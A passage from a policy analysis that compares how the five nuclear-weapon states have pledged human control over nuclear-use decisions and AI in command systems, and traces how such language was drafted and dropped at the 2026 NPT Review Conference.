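The way the affirmation got there fits the theory less well. Mexico and its co-sponsors quoted the Lima sentence in their draft, but this did not win them the votes of the United States or China, the two states that had agreed to it. The sponsors had also asked for much more than the two states affirmed in Lima.

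REAIM has had a similar effect. Its two founders led the General Assembly's broad resolutions on military AI but abstained on the nuclear text. However, in the report that followed from the first of those broad resolutions, Secretary-General António Guterres urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on their use, as Bruun and colleagues describe. In its submission for the report, Pakistan urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control. The report also records a complaint that initiatives outside the UN, however useful, risk fragmenting the work and undermining more inclusive efforts.

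Much less has reached the P5 Process, whose five members have published no joint version of the Lima sentence. No definition of human control has come out of Lima, Shenzhen or the REAIM summits. Saltini and Pan's sequence depends on the first two states at least partly working out such a definition before the others join.

### When leaders change

Opponents of starting with leaders can point out that the Lima agreement had no known follow-up for well over a year. Shanahan called the agreement an important beginning but thought it remained to be seen whether current or later administrations would follow through. Bessent later presented the Shenzhen understanding as a major achievement of Trump's trip, and did not mention Lima in his reported remarks. If each president has to announce the principle again, officials may never get to discuss what it means.

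The principle of human control has survived, but the joint work that might have given it a shared meaning has lapsed. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT parties that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Biden and Trump have therefore both supported the principle, and Xi has been in office throughout.

A UN text does not fully protect against this, since the United States also reversed its vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025. But resolution 80/23 put its subject on the Assembly's next agenda without needing either president's consent, whereas the US–China dialogue meets only if both governments still want it. The two governments could make the dialogue less fragile by adding the Lima sentence to its agenda and naming the officials responsible. This would give civil servants a reason to keep meeting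 after the leaders move on to other subjects.

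## Do the five states' separate promises amount to one principle?

All five nuclear-weapon states have affirmed in writing that humans control their nuclear weapons. If their pledges match, a P5 declaration or a UN resolution would only have to record an existing agreement; otherwise, diplomats would first have to negotiate one. The Arms Control Association sees a "broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop when leaders decide on nuclear use. The wording of the pledges supports this for the decision itself, but the five states have promised quite different things about the steps before and after it.

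### What each government wrote

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) jointly made the broadest pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July for the NPT Review Conference, which opened three days later. They promised that humans would control and take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a government's decision on the use of nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy. The three-page paper does not mention AI.

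The sentence is the seventh of nine measures that the three governments thought the conference might endorse, so they evidently hoped others would adopt it. Two neighbouring measures also matter for AI: giving leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do, and keeping the weapons under "persistent positive control". But the three condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" in the first paragraph, so Russia could hardly have endorsed the paper, whatever it thought of the seventh measure.

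The United States has restated the commitment three times in its own documents, all of which the Arms Control Association quotes. In the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for critical actions that inform or execute "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The word "terminate" was not in the July text. It means a person must also take part when the president orders a halt, for example by recalling bombers.

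Congress adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024. Under this section, AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Unlike the three governments in 2022, Congress named AI. But the clause on human action covers only the carrying out of an order, so software could prepare everything the president sees without breaching it.

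The standing of the 2022 review became less certain in March 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no new review and that the 2018 review from President Trump's first term was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The 2018 review does not mention AI. However, the Trump administration had already repeated the broad pledge at the UN in October 2025, and in May 2026 it included a version in its national report to the Review Conference, under which a human would stay in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use.

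This version omits the words "all actions critical to". That could make it stricter than the old one, because no step is exempt as non-critical, or looser, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough. Other delegations had a chance to ask which was meant, because the United States held a voluntary side event on the report during the conference.

The British government made the first of these pledges in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, promising that "human political control of our nuclear weapons" would continue at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". "Political control" seems to mean control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the government used almost the same phrase in its 2025 defence review to explain why only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. The United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20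 and 21* (2025) repeats that rule and contains no pledge on AI, though the government warned that it had left out some topics for length.

France has not written a separate promise. Its national report for the 2026 conference, dated 7 March 2025 by the UN's library, refers back to the 2022 commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

China has two relevant texts, the Lima affirmation of November 2024 on human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and a white paper on arms control of 27 November 2025. In the white paper, the Chinese government called it "essential to ensure that human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and wanted "all relevant weapons systems" under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Tianjiao Jiang notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that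 the white paper was the first to include a chapter on security in emerging fields such as AI.

The sentence does not single out nuclear weapons, and the government does not mention AI in its account of nuclear command elsewhere in the white paper. There it describes a highly centralised system in which units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, and it credits laws and "reliable technical means" with preventing accidental or unauthorised launches. The two passages amount to a Chinese pledge about AI and nuclear weapons only when read together. Lima is the only text that makes the link directly.

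Russia was the last of the five to make such a statement, in its 2026 national report. Strategic Simplicity's newsletter *Messages from Moscow* (2026), which quotes the report's English text, describes this as the first known Russian statement of its kind. Russia repeated that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, then wrote that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the country's top military and political leaders. It called this an "absolute constant" against a background of "technological progress", but the passage does not mention AI explicitly.

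The Arms Control Association uses a machine translation that has "strict oversight" where the newsletter has "strict control", probably because the Russian word *kontrol* can mean either. Leaders who only oversee a system might be on the loop rather than in the loop, so an official English explanation of the word would be useful.

In separate comments to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI an important constraint, without singling out nuclear weapons. It also opposed putting phrases such as "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, arguing that they lack a clear legal definition, though its own nuclear pledge relies on "human involvement" without defining it.

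India and Pakistan have made similar statements. Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan wrote to the UN that some states had promised to keep meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, and that it supported this principle. Pakistan also endorsed the broad Western wording at the REAIM summit in Seoul. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

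### How the pledges differ

The table compares the five states' texts on four questions. The French report has no separate row because it relies on the working paper.

| Text | What it covers | Fact or undertaking | Names AI? | Who is the human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western working paper, July 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute a decision | Undertaking, based on existing policy | No | Unspecified |
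| US posture review, October 2022 | The same, for starting and ending nuclear use | Undertaking | Not in the pledge | Unspecified for the actions; the president decides |
| US section 1638, December 2024 | Execution | Statement of policy | Yes | Whoever carries out the president's decision |
| US national report, May 2026 | Informing and executing, for starting and ending nuclear use | Undertaking | Not in the pledge | Unspecified for the actions; the president decides |
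| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Undertaking | Yes | A political leader, in practice the prime minister |
| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | The decision | A need that both leaders affirmed | Not in the pledge | Unspecified |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | A standard for states in general | By context | "Human beings" |
| Russian national report, 2026 | The decision, plus "the field of nuclear weapons" | Fact | No | The president, with the top leadership in control |

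Only the American texts use the phrase "in the loop". The others refer to control, involvement, judgment or responsibility. Commentators who call the consensus "human in the loop" are applying an American term to governments that have not adopted it.

Whether a state describes its current practice or promises future conduct affects what other states can complain about. The three Western states said what they will do, so a later change of system would break a promise. Russia described what it does now. If it automated part of its system next year, its 2026 statement would still have been true when it was made, although Russia would find the words "absolute constant" hard to explain. China set a standard that it presumably means to meet, but did not quite say that it does.

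Leaving out AI is less of a weakness than it seems, because a promise that a human will decide covers any machine, including an old relay or a rule-based program, and states can apply it without first agreeing on what counts as AI. The omission would also avoid one of Russia's complaints about the UN text.

*Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), part of the NPT Briefing Book, reprints official policies that are more precise than the pledges about who decides on nuclear use. In France the president alone is responsible, and in March 2026 Emmanuel Macron said France would not share the decision, its planning or its conduct with allies. In Britain the prime minister decides, and in Russia the president does. The Chinese white paper refers to the Central Military Commission, a body of several people, and does not explain how its members reach a decision.

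Far less is public about the people below the leader. Macron wants European partners to contribute to early warning, and he mentioned JEWEL, a joint programme for detecting missiles from space, so German officers might one day be among the people who inform a French president about an attack. The 2022 pledge would require a human at that stage, but it does not specify which country that person must serve.

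### Four systems under each pledge

Suppose a government is considering four systems for its NC3:

- An automatic launcher fires missiles if sensors register nuclear explosions at home and the capital stops responding.
- An AI attack alarm compares satellite and radar data and reports that missiles are on the way.
- An AI planning tool drafts strike options for the leader within two minutes.
- An AI routing program chooses the path by which a launch order travels, without asking an operator.

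The table applies each text to them on its own. "Permits" means only that the wording does not rule the system out.

| Text | Automatic launch | AI attack alarm | AI-drafted strike options | AI routing of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western working paper and US posture review, 2022 | Forbids | Permits if a person confirms the alarm | Permits if a person reviews the options | Depends on whether routing is "critical" |
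| US section 1638 | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits if people still send and carry out the order |
| US national report, 2026 | Forbids | Permits if a person confirms the alarm | Permits if a person reviews the options | Unclear |
| British AI strategy | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Lima affirmation | Forbids, unless a leader armed it | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Chinese white paper | Forbids, unless a leader armed it | Probably permits | Probably permits | Probably permits |
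| Russian national report | Forbids, unless a leader armed it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

No pledge allows a launcher to start a nuclear strike that no leader has ordered. The difficult case is a launcher that a leader switches on during a crisis, in case an attack kills him. He could claim that he had made the decision and the machine was only carrying it out. The Lima sentence does not specify when the decision must be made, and the Chinese white paper covers unauthorised actions, whereas this launch would be authorised. Under Russia's statement, too, the president would have made the decision.

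The Western texts are stricter on this point. Firing a missile is plainly an action critical to executing a decision, and no human controls the launcher when it fires. The British promise of political control "at all times" would also fail once the leader was dead. Britain's letters of last resort may still apply after the prime minister who wrote them has died, but a submarine's captain and crew would still have to act on them.

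The attack alarm divides the states differently. Everyone else has limited time to act once a report says missiles are coming, so it is hard to argue that confirming the report is not critical to informing the leader. Under the 2022 working paper, an officer would therefore have to confirm the alarm before it reached the president. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, writes that AI could further automate the vetting of possible launches before leaders hear of them. The Western three have promised to keep a person at this step, though an officer with only ten seconds to press a button might satisfy the wording.

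China has made no such promise, because warning software is probably not a "weapons system" and the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Russia's position is less clear. Under its 2024 doctrine, the president may consider nuclear use after receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, or that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones has taken place and they have crossed the border. The second condition would require sorting a very large number of objects quickly, a task well suited to AI. The doctrine does not specify who judges whether the data are reliable. "Decisive human involvement" could mean that an officer confirms the warning, or only that the president decides how to respond to it.

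The strike options show a possible loophole in the Western wording. If a president reads a list that software drafted and picks an option, one could say that the president was the human who took part in informing the decision. But the promise about informing would then add nothing to the promise about deciding. Presumably, then, the three governments mean that someone else checks the list first, but they have not said so.

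The requirement would also restrict the three states to different degrees. British submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, according to the United Kingdom, so British planners would normally have time to write or review options themselves, and the requirement could ask almost nothing more of them. American planners might have only the few minutes that General Cotton had in mind, so it could rule out something the United States wants.

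Routing is the least worrying of the four for most purposes. It would probably satisfy section 1638, because a president has already decided and crews still have to authenticate the order and act on it. Whether it satisfies the working paper depends on whether choosing a path is critical. A government could argue that it isn't, because no human decision changes, or that it is, because a bad choice could delay an order to stop. The 2026 American wording doesn't settle the question, because it is unclear whether a human must be in the loop for each step or only for the execution as a whole.

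### The narrowest and widest common wording

A sentence that all five have in effect accepted has to start from the decision, since this is all that China has clearly promised in relation to nuclear weapons. The United States made the same promise in Lima, and Russia has written that its president decides. France and Britain need one further step. Strictly, their 2022 text covers actions that inform or execute a decision, not the decision itself, but their national policies reserve that decision for the president and the prime minister. The narrowest common wording is therefore:

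*A human being makes any decision to use nuclear weapons.*

Almost any addition would produce wording that at least one state has not yet agreed to. Adding "and always will" would turn Russia's statement of fact into a promise, though a small one. "Whatever use we make of AI" would go beyond the French and Russian texts on nuclear weapons, neither of which is known to mention AI. "The head of state or government" would not describe China's commission. "At the time of launch" would rule out a launcher armed in advance, and only the Western texts do that now.

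The last omission is the most serious. A launch by a system armed in advance is still fully autonomous, but the narrowest statement common to all five states does not clearly forbid it, because a leader could say he made the decision when he armed the system. So although all five have ruled out the plainest form of autonomous launch, they have not yet accepted a complete ban.

The widest wording that at least three have accepted is the sentence of July 2022. In plainer language, it comes to this:

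*Humans will control and take part in every action that is critical to informing a decision on nuclear use or to carrying it out.*

France, Britain and the United States wrote the text, and Pakistan has endorsed nearly identical words. Only the United States supports its addition about ending nuclear use, so the shared principle cannot include it.

Russia may be closer to the wide sentence than to the narrow one, because its phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover warning, planning, transmission and perhaps storage. If Russian officials said they meant at least warning and transmission, four of the five states would have accepted something like the Western standard, and China would be the exception. But Russian officials would have to agree to clarify a phrase they may have chosen for its vagueness.

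### The case for a working consensus

Supporters of the consensus can point to how quickly the texts have accumulated. Three states made the broad pledge in 2022, China and the United States affirmed the narrow one in 2024, and India and Russia followed in 2026. None of these governments has claimed a right to let a machine decide. The American commitment has also survived a change of president.

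The pledges also rest on an arrangement older than AI, in which each state reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for a person or small group at the top. Leaders have an obvious interest in keeping that power. In early 2025, Saltini thought the five seemed to agree implicitly that nuclear decisions could not be fully autonomous. Russia had made no official statement then, but she found a consensus among Russian experts that human judgment should remain central. The Russian report has since confirmed this.

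Separate promises have also grown into a shared one before. In 1994 China and Russia declared that they would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other, and China and the United States made a similar declaration in June 1998. In May 2000 all five states issued a joint statement that their nuclear weapons were not targeted at any state, according to the white paper published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Like the pledges on human control, this promise was short and required little disclosure. On this view, the pledges on human control are roughly where the targeting promises were in 1998.

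### The case for five different promises

The opposing case is that a principle has to make clear what each state may do, and that these texts mostly do not. In 2023 Saltini found that all five states accepted the idea of humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlapped. More texts have appeared since, but the comparison above suggests that the overlap is still small. Saltini and Pan argue that such promises create a false sense of security, since a state can keep its promise while the risk of an accidental launch rises.

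China has also given reason to doubt that it wants a single standard. In its 2025 white paper, it wrote that nuclear-weapon states differ too much in their forces, policies and surroundings for any risk-reduction measure to apply to all of them. It did not make this point about AI in particular, and it had joined the United States in the Lima affirmation a year earlier. But a Chinese diplomat could use the same argument against a common rule on warning systems.

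One way to test the two cases is to ask who could accuse whom of a breach. Suppose China connected an AI planning tool directly to the Central Military Commission, with no officer checking its proposals. The United States might say this violated the principle of human control. China could reply that it had promised human control over the decision, and that the commission still made that decision. If the United States installed the same tool for its president, it would probably be breaking its own 2026 commitment. If Russia did so, nobody outside its government could say whether it had broken a promise.

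If any of the five let a machine start a nuclear strike with no leader involved, the other four could quote that government's own words against it. To that extent the separate promises amount to one useful principle, even if it mostly forbids something that no leader is known to want. For warning, planning and the transmission of orders, only the three Western states have accepted the principle, and they have not publicly agreed on what "critical" means. A common text could start by specifying whether the human decision must come at the moment of launch or can come hours before, since the present pledges are weakest on that point.

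## Could the five accept a common text? The 2026 NPT Review Conference

In May 2026, the five had a chance to accept together a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons at the NPT Review Conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Any final document needed the consent of every state at the conference. The conference president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, included language on human control in his first three drafts but left it out of the last two. The conference then failed over other matters, so none of the five had to say publicly whether it would have accepted the sentence.

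### The first three drafts

Viet circulated a 13-page "zero draft" on 6 May, ten days into the conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), he proposed that the conference call for human control over nuclear weapons to be effectively maintained "at all times". He also wanted the parties to work towards measures against the risks of emerging technologies, such as interference with communications and command and control, and entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. If a satellite serves both, an attack on it during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one. The zero draft did not mention AI.

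It is not known whether a particular government suggested the sentence. The idea had been before the NPT parties since 2022, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States listed "human control and involvement" among the measures a Review Conference might endorse.

Many states supported Viet's language, but several found it too weak. Some wanted more on AI in nuclear command and control. Others wanted the conference to require the nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions to use the weapons. The Arms Control Association does not name any of these states. The Arab Group, whose members also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, told the plenary on 18 May that Viet's successive drafts were the best route to consensus, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The group was supporting the drafts as a whole and did not mention AI in those remarks.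 At the First Committee five months later, the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control of military AI.

Viet issued a first revision on 13 May. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that he added the words "in particular artificial intelligence" to the passage on emerging technologies because several states had pressed for stronger language. He also rewrote the sentence on human control. According to *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unsigned and unverified comparison of the drafts, the revised sentence refers to human control over "decisions to employ nuclear weapons". Viet also proposed that the conference welcome the statements the nuclear-weapon states had already made "to this effect".

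This sentence was narrower than the first one. Control over nuclear weapons could include how crews store and move them, and perhaps the computers that aim them, whereas control over decisions to employ them is close to what China and the United States affirmed in Lima. The states that asked for stronger language may have helped to narrow the sentence, since the requirement they wanted was also about decisions. By welcoming the five states' own statements, the conference would have signalled that it was asking them for little beyond what they had already promised.

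In his second revision, on 17 May, Viet called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) quotes the same phrase, which is some reason to trust the unsigned comparison. Viet removed his two examples of risk, so the paragraph no longer referred to command and control. He added that the parties should also try to make the most of emerging technologies' potential to help disarmament and non-proliferation.

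Those changes also addressed complaints that some of the five had made about the Mexican draft. The Western three had found mention of benefits lacking in that draft. Viet's paragraph now mentioned them, though only for disarmament and non-proliferation. It also left out NC3, which China had considered too sensitive.

The second revision did much less to meet Russia's objections. Viet still did not define human control, and he wanted the discussions to include all the NPT parties, not mainly states with nuclear weapons. Judging by the five's public statements, Russia therefore had the most reason to oppose the revision.

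| Draft | Date | Human control | Emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Over nuclear weapons, at all times | Reduce risks, including to command and control; AI not named |
| First revision | 13 May | Over decisions to employ nuclear weapons; five states' statements welcomed | Same risks, with AI named |
| Second revision | 17 May | The same, now "full and effective" | Reduce risks of AI and use benefits for disarmament; command and control not mentioned |
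| Third revision | 21 May | None | Discuss "risks and benefits"; AI not named |
| Fourth revision | 22 May | None | Discuss "risks and benefits"; AI not named |

The second revision also went slightly further than the narrowest principle that all five have in effect accepted, that a human makes any decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has described its present practice, but the conference would have called on it to maintain that practice "at all times". The word "full" could also have caused trouble for Russia and China, because neither has clearly ruled out a launcher that a leader arms in advance, and such a launcher is hard to reconcile with that word.

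### What replaced the sentence

Viet circulated the third revision on 21 May, with one day of the conference left. He had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preamble from 19 clauses to 7. Elbahtimy found no mention of human control in the revision. Viet had instead included "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of subjects that might help to reduce nuclear risks, which a government could satisfy just by taking part in such discussions.

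Viet had also weakened the surrounding section. In the second revision, the conference would have urged the nuclear-weapon states to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", such as keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert. In the third, it would only have asked them to "explore voluntary measures", and would have added that no measure fits every case. China had argued much the same in its 2025 white paper, so Viet was probably trying to meet China's concerns as well as Russia's.

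The fourth revision followed on the last day. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that Viet kept the phrase about risks and benefits and did not restore the reference to human control. He told delegates the text was a genuine attempt to find common ground, but he did not put it forward for adoption.

### Did Russia alone object?

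One news outlet, InDepthNews (2026), reported that only Russia had opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts. The claim is plausible, but the other evidence does not settle it.

Elbahtimy writes that removing the language would ease objections from "states" reluctant to accept binding constraints on military AI, but he does not say which states. Arms Control Association observers at the conference often reported which governments opposed what. They named France and Russia as objecting to calls for more urgent disarmament, and the United States and Russia as opposing a paragraph on no first use. On AI, they reported only requests for stronger wording. A Russian objection in the open meetings before 16 May would have been worth reporting, but the observers had dozens of subjects to cover and could have left it out.

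The transcripts of the following week do not help much, because the delegates ran out of time. On 18 May they began going through the second revision paragraph by paragraph. Late in the afternoon, when they were still on operative paragraph 6, Viet pointed out that 85 more remained. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) shows that they finished the day on paragraphs 10 to 14, while human control was in paragraph 59. Russia spoke often that afternoon and asked for several deletions, but these concerned Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and compliance with the treaty.

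Elbahtimy notes that the plenary sessions were then closed before the third revision appeared, so that draft gave the public its first view of the compromises Viet had in mind. Viet had also asked delegations to send him written proposals on the most disputed paragraphs and offered to consult them privately. An objection made in a closed session, in writing or in a private consultation might never become public. If Russia objected earlier, in the committee on disarmament that debated the first two drafts, the records of those meetings could still confirm it.

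The InDepthNews account also contains small errors. It describes the deleted passage as being about AI in nuclear command and control systems, but Viet had already removed command and control from the paragraph. It also says he dropped the language "entirely", although a vague phrase about emerging technologies remained. These errors do not make the claim about Russia false, but nobody else has confirmed that claim, and an account that gets easily checked details wrong is weak evidence for it.

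Some indirect evidence supports this. In October 2025 Russia had criticised "human control" as undefined. On 14 May it made a similar complaint about another part of the first revision, saying that the word "norm" in a clause on nuclear testing was too "abstract". But Russia had also told the conference in its national report that it ensures "decisive human involvement", so it had less reason than before to oppose the principle.

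Other governments may also have had motives. The United States had rejected what it called global governance of AI, and may not have wanted AI singled out. China had abstained in the First Committee even on the paragraph that put AI in NC3 on the next year's agenda. On 18 May its delegate said he was still waiting for instructions on the second revision and that everyone would probably have to accept deletions from it.

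It is also possible that nobody threatened to block the document over this paragraph, and that Viet removed it because he was cutting the text by half. However, he kept the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and moved it from the preamble to the first operative paragraph. A sentence on human control would have taken up no more space, so he probably expected it to cause difficulty.

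Russia probably objected, but it is unproven whether it was the only state to do so. The public record doesn't include any reasons that states gave in May. The closest substitutes are Russia's October 2025 speech and Elbahtimy's remark about reluctance to accept constraints.

### Why the conference failed

A dispute about Iran prevented agreement. Paragraph 15 of the last draft included a line stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which Viet kept in brackets to show that it was still disputed. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet called the paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse,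 but said there had been difficulties in more than one section.

Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, write that the failure was "quickly pinned" on that single paragraph. There had been other disputes. Viet had deleted paragraphs on North Korea, no first use and nuclear sharing, the arrangement under which the United States bases nuclear weapons in allied countries. He had also removed the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia has seized. Russia had blocked the 2022 document over Ukraine. These deletions did not produce an agreement, and neither did removing the language on human control a day before the conference ended.

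Four of the five expressed regret at the outcome. The American delegate said that his government was "prepared to join" a consensus on the fourth revision, and the Russian delegate said that he deeply regretted that Viet had not tabled it. China and the United Kingdom regretted the lack of agreement in more general terms. Regret is easy to express after a text has failed, but these remarks suggest that the five could probably have accepted one whose only reference to the subject was a promise to discuss emerging technologies.

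The conference also failed to adopt a procedure that might have mattered more than the sentence. Under the third revision, every Review Conference would have held a session on the national report of each nuclear-weapon state, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. Other parties could have asked Russia what "decisive human involvement" covers, or asked the United States whether an officer has to check a list of strike options that software has drafted. The United Nations reports that on the last day the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia rejected it and China objected to picking out one part of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on the proposal either. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

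### What voting and consensus did to the same idea

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a much broader demand for human control over NC3, against the votes of four of the five. Less than six months later, a narrower sentence was dropped from the NPT conference's draft before the final day. Part of the difference is that human control was the whole point of the Mexican resolution but only one of 93 paragraphs in the NPT text, and even its supporters might have given it up for something they wanted more. An objection also has a very different effect under the two procedures.

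When the First Committee votes separately on a paragraph, everyone can see which states oppose it and how outnumbered they are. Under consensus, a state can object to the president in private. The president then has to guess whether that state would block the whole document over the paragraph, and the safest choice is to delete it. A mild objection can therefore have the same result as a firm refusal, and other governments may never learn which it was.

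The need for consensus also had one good effect on the text. Viet needed all five states to agree, so between 6 and 17 May he moved steadily towards language they had used themselves. Mexico had less need to do this because its draft required only a majority in the First Committee, which it could win without any of the five. Viet ended with a paragraph that was limited to decisions and mentioned benefits, the changes most likely to win over states that had abstained on the Mexican draft. Mexico and its co-sponsors could start from his second revision if they want a new text for the First Committee.

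Adoption by consensus would also have carried more weight with the five. Chinese and Russian diplomats can say that their governments never accepted resolution 80/23, but they could not have said this about the second revision if the conference had adopted it.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Another review conference reached a similar impasse in November 2026. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, also decide by consensus, and they agreed only to further talks on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had worked on the subject since 2017 and was supposed to draft the elements of a possible agreement before the conference met.

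Most governments wanted more than this. A year earlier, 164 states had voted in the General Assembly for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The Assembly decides by vote, but in Geneva the size of the majority made no difference to a state that was content for the talks to continue without a result. Such a state can agree to further talks and appear cooperative without giving anything up.

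The comparison only partly applies to nuclear weapons, however. Several of the governments in the Geneva talks are developing autonomous weapons and expect to use them, so a prohibition could deny them weapons they want. None of the five is known to want a machine that decides on nuclear war. The Geneva talks were also about a possible treaty with new rules, while Viet was asking the five to repeat, in a non-binding document, roughly what each had already written.

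India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the conventional weapons treaty but not to the NPT, so consensus in Geneva would have needed more of the nuclear-armed states than consensus in New York. These differences should make it easier to agree on human control over nuclear decisions than on autonomous weapons. But the states in Geneva agreed to keep discussing autonomous weapons, while the NPT conference ended without any agreed follow-up on AI.

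### Is a joint text out of reach?

One could conclude from this that the five will not agree on a text. Conditions in May were about as good as they are likely to get. The sentence was short and had wide support, it disclosed nothing about anyone's systems, and in it the conference would have thanked the five for promises they had already made. It was still dropped four days after Viet put it in its final form.

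The supporters among the five do not seem to have fought for the paragraph on human control either. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had suggested nearly the same idea to the NPT parties in 2022, and the United States had just repeated its own pledge in its national report. Yet there is no public sign that any of them insisted on keeping the paragraph, although the United States was willing to risk the whole document over a sentence about Iran. The five, whose talks the United Kingdom was then chairing, did not issue a joint statement at the conference. If the governments that favour human control give it such low priority, one reluctant state can keep it out of a common text with little pressure.

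The more hopeful interpretation is that Viet dropped the paragraph because of a negotiable objection to its wording or to the forum. The rest of the conference offers some evidence that firm positions can soften. In the second week, the United States called the paragraphs on the nuclear test-ban treaty "problematic", and in the third it objected to any mention of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Viet kept references to both treaties in the fourth revision, and the United States said that it would have joined the consensus anyway. Russia never faced the same choice on human control, because Viet had already dropped that paragraph.

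Holding talks in the P5 Process would also remove some of Russia's known complaints. Only states with nuclear weapons would take part, and they could discuss AI together with missile defence and the rest of strategic stability if Moscow insisted. They could replace the undefined term "human control" with "decisive human involvement", a phrase from Russia's own report. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won, so Russia is still willing to endorse a short joint statement.

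The hopeful interpretation fits the evidence better, but only for a sentence limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It depends partly on the claim that Russia was the only objector, which comes from one press account. If China or the United States also objected, changing the wording to suit Russia would not be enough. Agreement would be harder still on a text that named AI, covered warning systems or called for "full" control, since Viet tried naming AI and calling for "full" control and had to retreat on both.

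France could test fairly easily whether wording is the real obstacle to a common text. As chair of the P5 Process, it could ask Russia to propose a sentence for all five states, using the words of Russia's own national report. If Russia refused, the obstacle would be something other than wording.

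## Would a ban on autonomous launch reduce the danger, and could it be checked?

Several specialists think the world would be hardly any safer if France succeeded and all five states declared that a human makes any decision to use nuclear weapons. They point out that no government seems to want a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but several want software to inform leaders of what is happening and how they could respond. The only limit either venue has produced on that software is the broad demand in resolution 80/23, which no nuclear-armed state supported.

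### The critics' case

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the launch decision, and he calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. His own example is a chain of command with no people between the satellite and radar data and the national leader, who receives a confident recommendation and says yes or no. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but the leader would know only what the system had reported. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which are no better defined but at least direct attention to what the person is supposed to do.

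Shanahan worries more about systems outside NC3. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, weapons and intelligence networks feed information into them or could do so. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of a rival's troop movements, and a colleague might copy the summary into an assessment for the president, who would not know that AI had played a part. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which a ban on autonomous launch would not require.

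AI outside nuclear weapons systems could also raise the danger. Lin writes that a country might be more tempted to strike first if it could use AI to find an enemy's missile submarines. He also imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites during a conventional war, including some that the other side's nuclear forces also use.

Saltini and Pan object that the pledges prescribe an arrangement instead of a result. They use an example from the American nuclear regulator, in which a safety rule for skydivers could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it. A pledge to keep a human in the loop is like a rule that requires a rip-cord but sets no minimum height.

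According to Su and colleagues, officials from some governments without nuclear weapons objected in closed meetings that a principle of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. This objection led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI.

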